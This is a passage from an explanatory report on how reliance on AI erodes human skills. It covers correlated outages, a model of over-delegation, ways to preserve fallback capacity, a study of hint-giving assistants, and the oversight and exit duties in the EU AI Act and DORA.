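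The lives that AI saves in ordinary months also count. In the invented endoscopy department described earlier, doctors with AI find adenomas in about 11 more patients a month than they did before they had it, and in about 12 fewer in the first month of an outage. Unless outages are very common, patients are better off if the department uses the AI. Doctors there can maintain fallback capacity by practising their unaided skills while still using the AI.

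The sum also leaves out whether everyone loses the AI at the same time. Take 100 hospitals, each with a 5% yearly chance of losing its AI. On average five lose it each year, whether the failures are independent or come from one shared supplier. If the failures are independent, there is less than a one in a million chance that 20 or more hospitals lose their AI in the same year, and neighbours can take the patients. If the hospitals share a supplier, there is a 5% chance each year that all 100 lose it at once and none can help the others.

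*ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a European Central Bank paper that found firms relying on the same AI technology can share a risk even if they use it for different tasks. For example, if a bank scores loans and a fund manages portfolios with the same model, a failure of that model could disrupt both.

### Whether unused skill is waste

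If the AI is reliable enough, paying to maintain some human skills is a waste. In the earlier example, keeping payroll clerks in practice cost $10,000 a year, and their skill was worth $60,000 in a year when the firm needed it. Ignoring the value of keeping the choice open, the firm should pay only if the chance of needing the clerks in a given year exceeds one in six. At 5%, it should let the skill go or find a cheaper way to keep some of it, such as training two clerks instead of six.

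An AI's reliability also depends on the infrastructure and suppliers behind it. The lawyers Lalone and Watson describe an infrastructure failure at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 that disrupted financial and consumer platforms for hours, followed by a faulty configuration change that caused widespread disruption at Microsoft Azure. Most AI services run in the cloud and are exposed to such failures. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the EU's rules for financial firms.

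Suppliers can also discontinue a product, raise its price or end a contract even when the system works perfectly. A customer whose staff can't do the work is then in a poor position to bargain. Uptime records don't measure this risk, which may grow as the customer becomes more dependent.

The strongest reason to keep fallback capacity for an AI that rarely goes down is that people may need to switch it off when it is running but wrong. An AI can be available every minute of the year and still use the wrong tax table. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how people who only supervise an AI lose the awareness they need to notice anomalies, challenge its output and step in. Greater reliability makes this worse because people get fewer chances to practise catching errors. Even if they notice a fault, they may leave the system on because they can't do the work themselves.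 This argument applies mainly to work where errors are serious and hard to reverse, so it doesn't justify preserving every skill.

### Why people delegate too much

Caosun and Aral found that workers who decide for themselves never fall into the augmentation trap if they account for the full value of their skill. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) add a cost of self-control and reach a less reassuring result.

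In their model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project that pays off now and a long one that pays more later. Working alone teaches the researcher, and using AI doesn't. Resisting an immediate reward is unpleasant, so each option's payoff falls by

$$\alpha(\tau - r)^2$$

where $r$ is the option's immediate payoff, $\tau$ is the best immediate payoff available, and $\alpha$ measures how hard resisting is. AI raises $\tau$ because it makes quick success more likely.

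Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI. A successful short project is worth 1, a successful long one 2 after discounting, and $\alpha = 1$.

| Option | Payoff if there is no AI | Payoff if AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long project, alone | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
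| Long project, with AI | – | 0.96 |

The payoff from doing the long project alone falls from 0.64 to 0.16, although the work is the same, because the researcher must now resist a more tempting option. Once skilled, the researcher would earn 1 in every period, but with a discount factor below about 0.95, the researcher takes the 0.96 and never becomes skilled. Between about 0.89 and 0.95, the researcher ends up worse off than if AI didn't exist, despite foreseeing all of this.

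Fudenberg and Levine call this effect "blowing off". With a larger $\alpha$, AI can instead push the researcher into short projects, which they call discouragement. A patient researcher may refuse the AI and still switch to short projects, because the temptation makes long ones harder. This last effect, reversal, disappears if the cost of self-control rises in proportion to the temptation instead of with its square. AI can also lead someone to acquire skill they would otherwise have skipped, because it makes staying unskilled less pleasant, but this doesn't make the person better off.

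The model covers one worker who either hands over a project completely or doesn't use AI at all, so it leaves out AI tutoring and work shared with AI. It does imply that rules removing access during training should work better than advice to use AI less, because an AI that is available but unused is still a temptation. Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access.

In Catrinescu's model, every figure a manager sees improves when AI replaces junior work. Unless the firm keeps apprenticeships, the savings are worth more than ten times the measurable long-run cost to the manager. The organisation bears the rest of the cost later, and it appears in no account. Wage savings don't show whether the firm can still train its next senior staff.

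The example team shows how a sensible limit can look like a mistake. Suppose its firm wants skill to stay above 0.7. The team's skill falls to that level after about 19 months of delegating 80% of its work, and from then on the team can delegate only 30%. Output drops at once from 1.26 to 1.06. If the team had kept delegating 80%, its output would have taken another 20 months to fall that far. A manager who expects to move on within that time has an incentive to resist the limit.

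### Three ways to keep the capacity

A designer can use the fallback penalty to make the AI's reward account for lost capacity, and the expected-cost sum suggests how large the penalty should be. If the reward counts years of output and the penalty $d_W$ runs from 0 to 1, the scaling factor $\beta$ should be $h/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the yearly discount rate. With $h$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 10%, $\beta$ is 0.5. This is a minimum because it leaves out the value of being able to refuse the AI, and it has the same limitations as the expected-cost sum.

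Alternatively, an employer or regulator can set a minimum standard for unassisted performance and test whether people meet it, or require a certain amount of practice without AI.

| | Price in the AI's reward | Tested floor | Required practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply it | The developer that trains the AI | Employers, professional bodies, regulators | The same, and individuals |
| What they need to know | How people would cope without the AI, now and if it had never acted | What level is good enough | Which tasks fade, and how fast |
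| Main cost | Research, and an AI that is sometimes less helpful | Tests, and retraining for people who fail | Output lost during practice |
| Main weakness | Nobody has tried it on human skills | Short tests misjudge people | Time spent doesn't guarantee skill |

Of the three, only the price could change what the AI does from moment to moment, for example by leading it to explain a payslip instead of filling it in. But the developer rarely sees the customer's staff work unaided, so it has to guess how much ability they have lost. The customer could supply test results, but few customers have any.

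With a floor, no one has to work out what caused the loss, because all that matters is whether the clerks can still run payroll. That is hard to measure with a short test. If the floor is 80% and each clerk gets 20 test payslips, someone who would get 70% right in the long run still passes about one time in four. A longer test or a test of the whole team would be more accurate but would take more time away from work.

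An organization can schedule practice without any test. If payroll takes ten working days a month by hand and one with AI, doing it by hand every sixth month adds 18 working days a year. It is uncertain how much practice is enough. The most pessimistic model described earlier predicts that doing 20% of the work unassisted would preserve less than a third of full skill.

A sensible default is to require practice for work that matters, and to add a tested minimum level of human capacity where a shortfall could kill people. A penalty in the AI's reward for losing that capacity can follow once someone has tested it. Good manuals and people who can teach are also worth funding, because they speed up relearning, while practice slows forgetting. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning decides whether a population can come back from relying on AI, and the speed of forgetting determines how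 easily it tips into that reliance and how long a temporary AI advantage must last to lock people in.

### Tools designed to preserve skill

All three approaches would cost less if AI tools did less damage to skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to reduce that damage without restricting what the AI would do. In August 2026 they had 704 people in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six alone. Most had an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers only on request.

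One group saw a short message after each problem describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Another group earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A third group got both the messages and the points, and a control group had no AI.

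| Group | Correct during practice | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the final test by about 50%. The evidence for the second effect is fairly weak, because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. The points made people use the assistant less, but they didn't significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test results. That counts against charging users for help, though the points had no cash value. Charging real money might work better, and so might charging people in a job rather than in a short online study.

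The feedback group did only two points better alone than people who had never had the AI, a gap that could easily be chance. The tool doesn't have to improve people's unaided work to preserve fallback capacity. If they do better with the AI and no worse without it, they have lost nothing. But Maier and colleagues tested people immediately after a short session, so the study can't show whether this would hold for a year of payroll. Their ordinary assistant also did no significant harm, perhaps because people had to ask for full answers.

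*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the result for the guided tutor in Turkish schools suggests, but does not establish, that better design can prevent the harm caused by an unrestricted chatbot. The review also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large gain.

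In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, participants with less education who had used an ordinary AI assistant did modestly better on the immediate follow-up questions than similar people who hadn't.

The large gains come mostly from AI that coaches people while they do the work. Coaching wouldn't save much labour for a firm that buys AI to avoid doing payroll, but the firm could use a coaching tool for the practice sessions and a different tool for the rest of the month.

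### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule about people's ability to take over from AI, but it does not require that they be able to do the work themselves. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms a safety component of a product. For these systems, *Article 14* (European Commission consolidated text) requires providers to make human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it safely. Under *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

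These duties could protect some skill, since people can hardly judge an output they don't understand. But stopping a system safely can still harm the people who depend on it. A hospital could halt its scheduling software in a second and have nobody who can draw up a rota. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The same criticism applies to lost skill, which depends on how an employer organises the work.

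*Article 15* allows, but does not require, providers to make high-risk systems robust through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A second computer system would count as redundancy. The high-risk duties do not start until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards explaining how to comply are still unfinished.

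Financial firms face a stricter rule under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 28, which Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) reproduces, requires them to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must plan for a supplier failing or its service getting worse, and be able to leave without disrupting their business or harming clients. They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They also need a way to move the service to another provider or bring it back in-house.

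A bank can therefore comply by switching to a second AI supplier, even if none of its staff could do the work. That protects clients if one company fails, but not if both suppliers depend on the same model or data centre, or if the bank has to stop using AI altogether. DORA's preamble also recommends transition periods during which a departing supplier keeps working. This gives people time to relearn the work, but a sudden outage would not. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that specialist AI developers could themselves come under direct European financial supervision.

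Aviation has gone furthest in protecting the skill itself. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. Airlines don't have to follow such alerts, but US rules do require their pilots to train in certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight and flying without reliable airspeed readings. An equivalent rule for payroll would require clerks to run it by hand every few months, with an error planted in the tax table.
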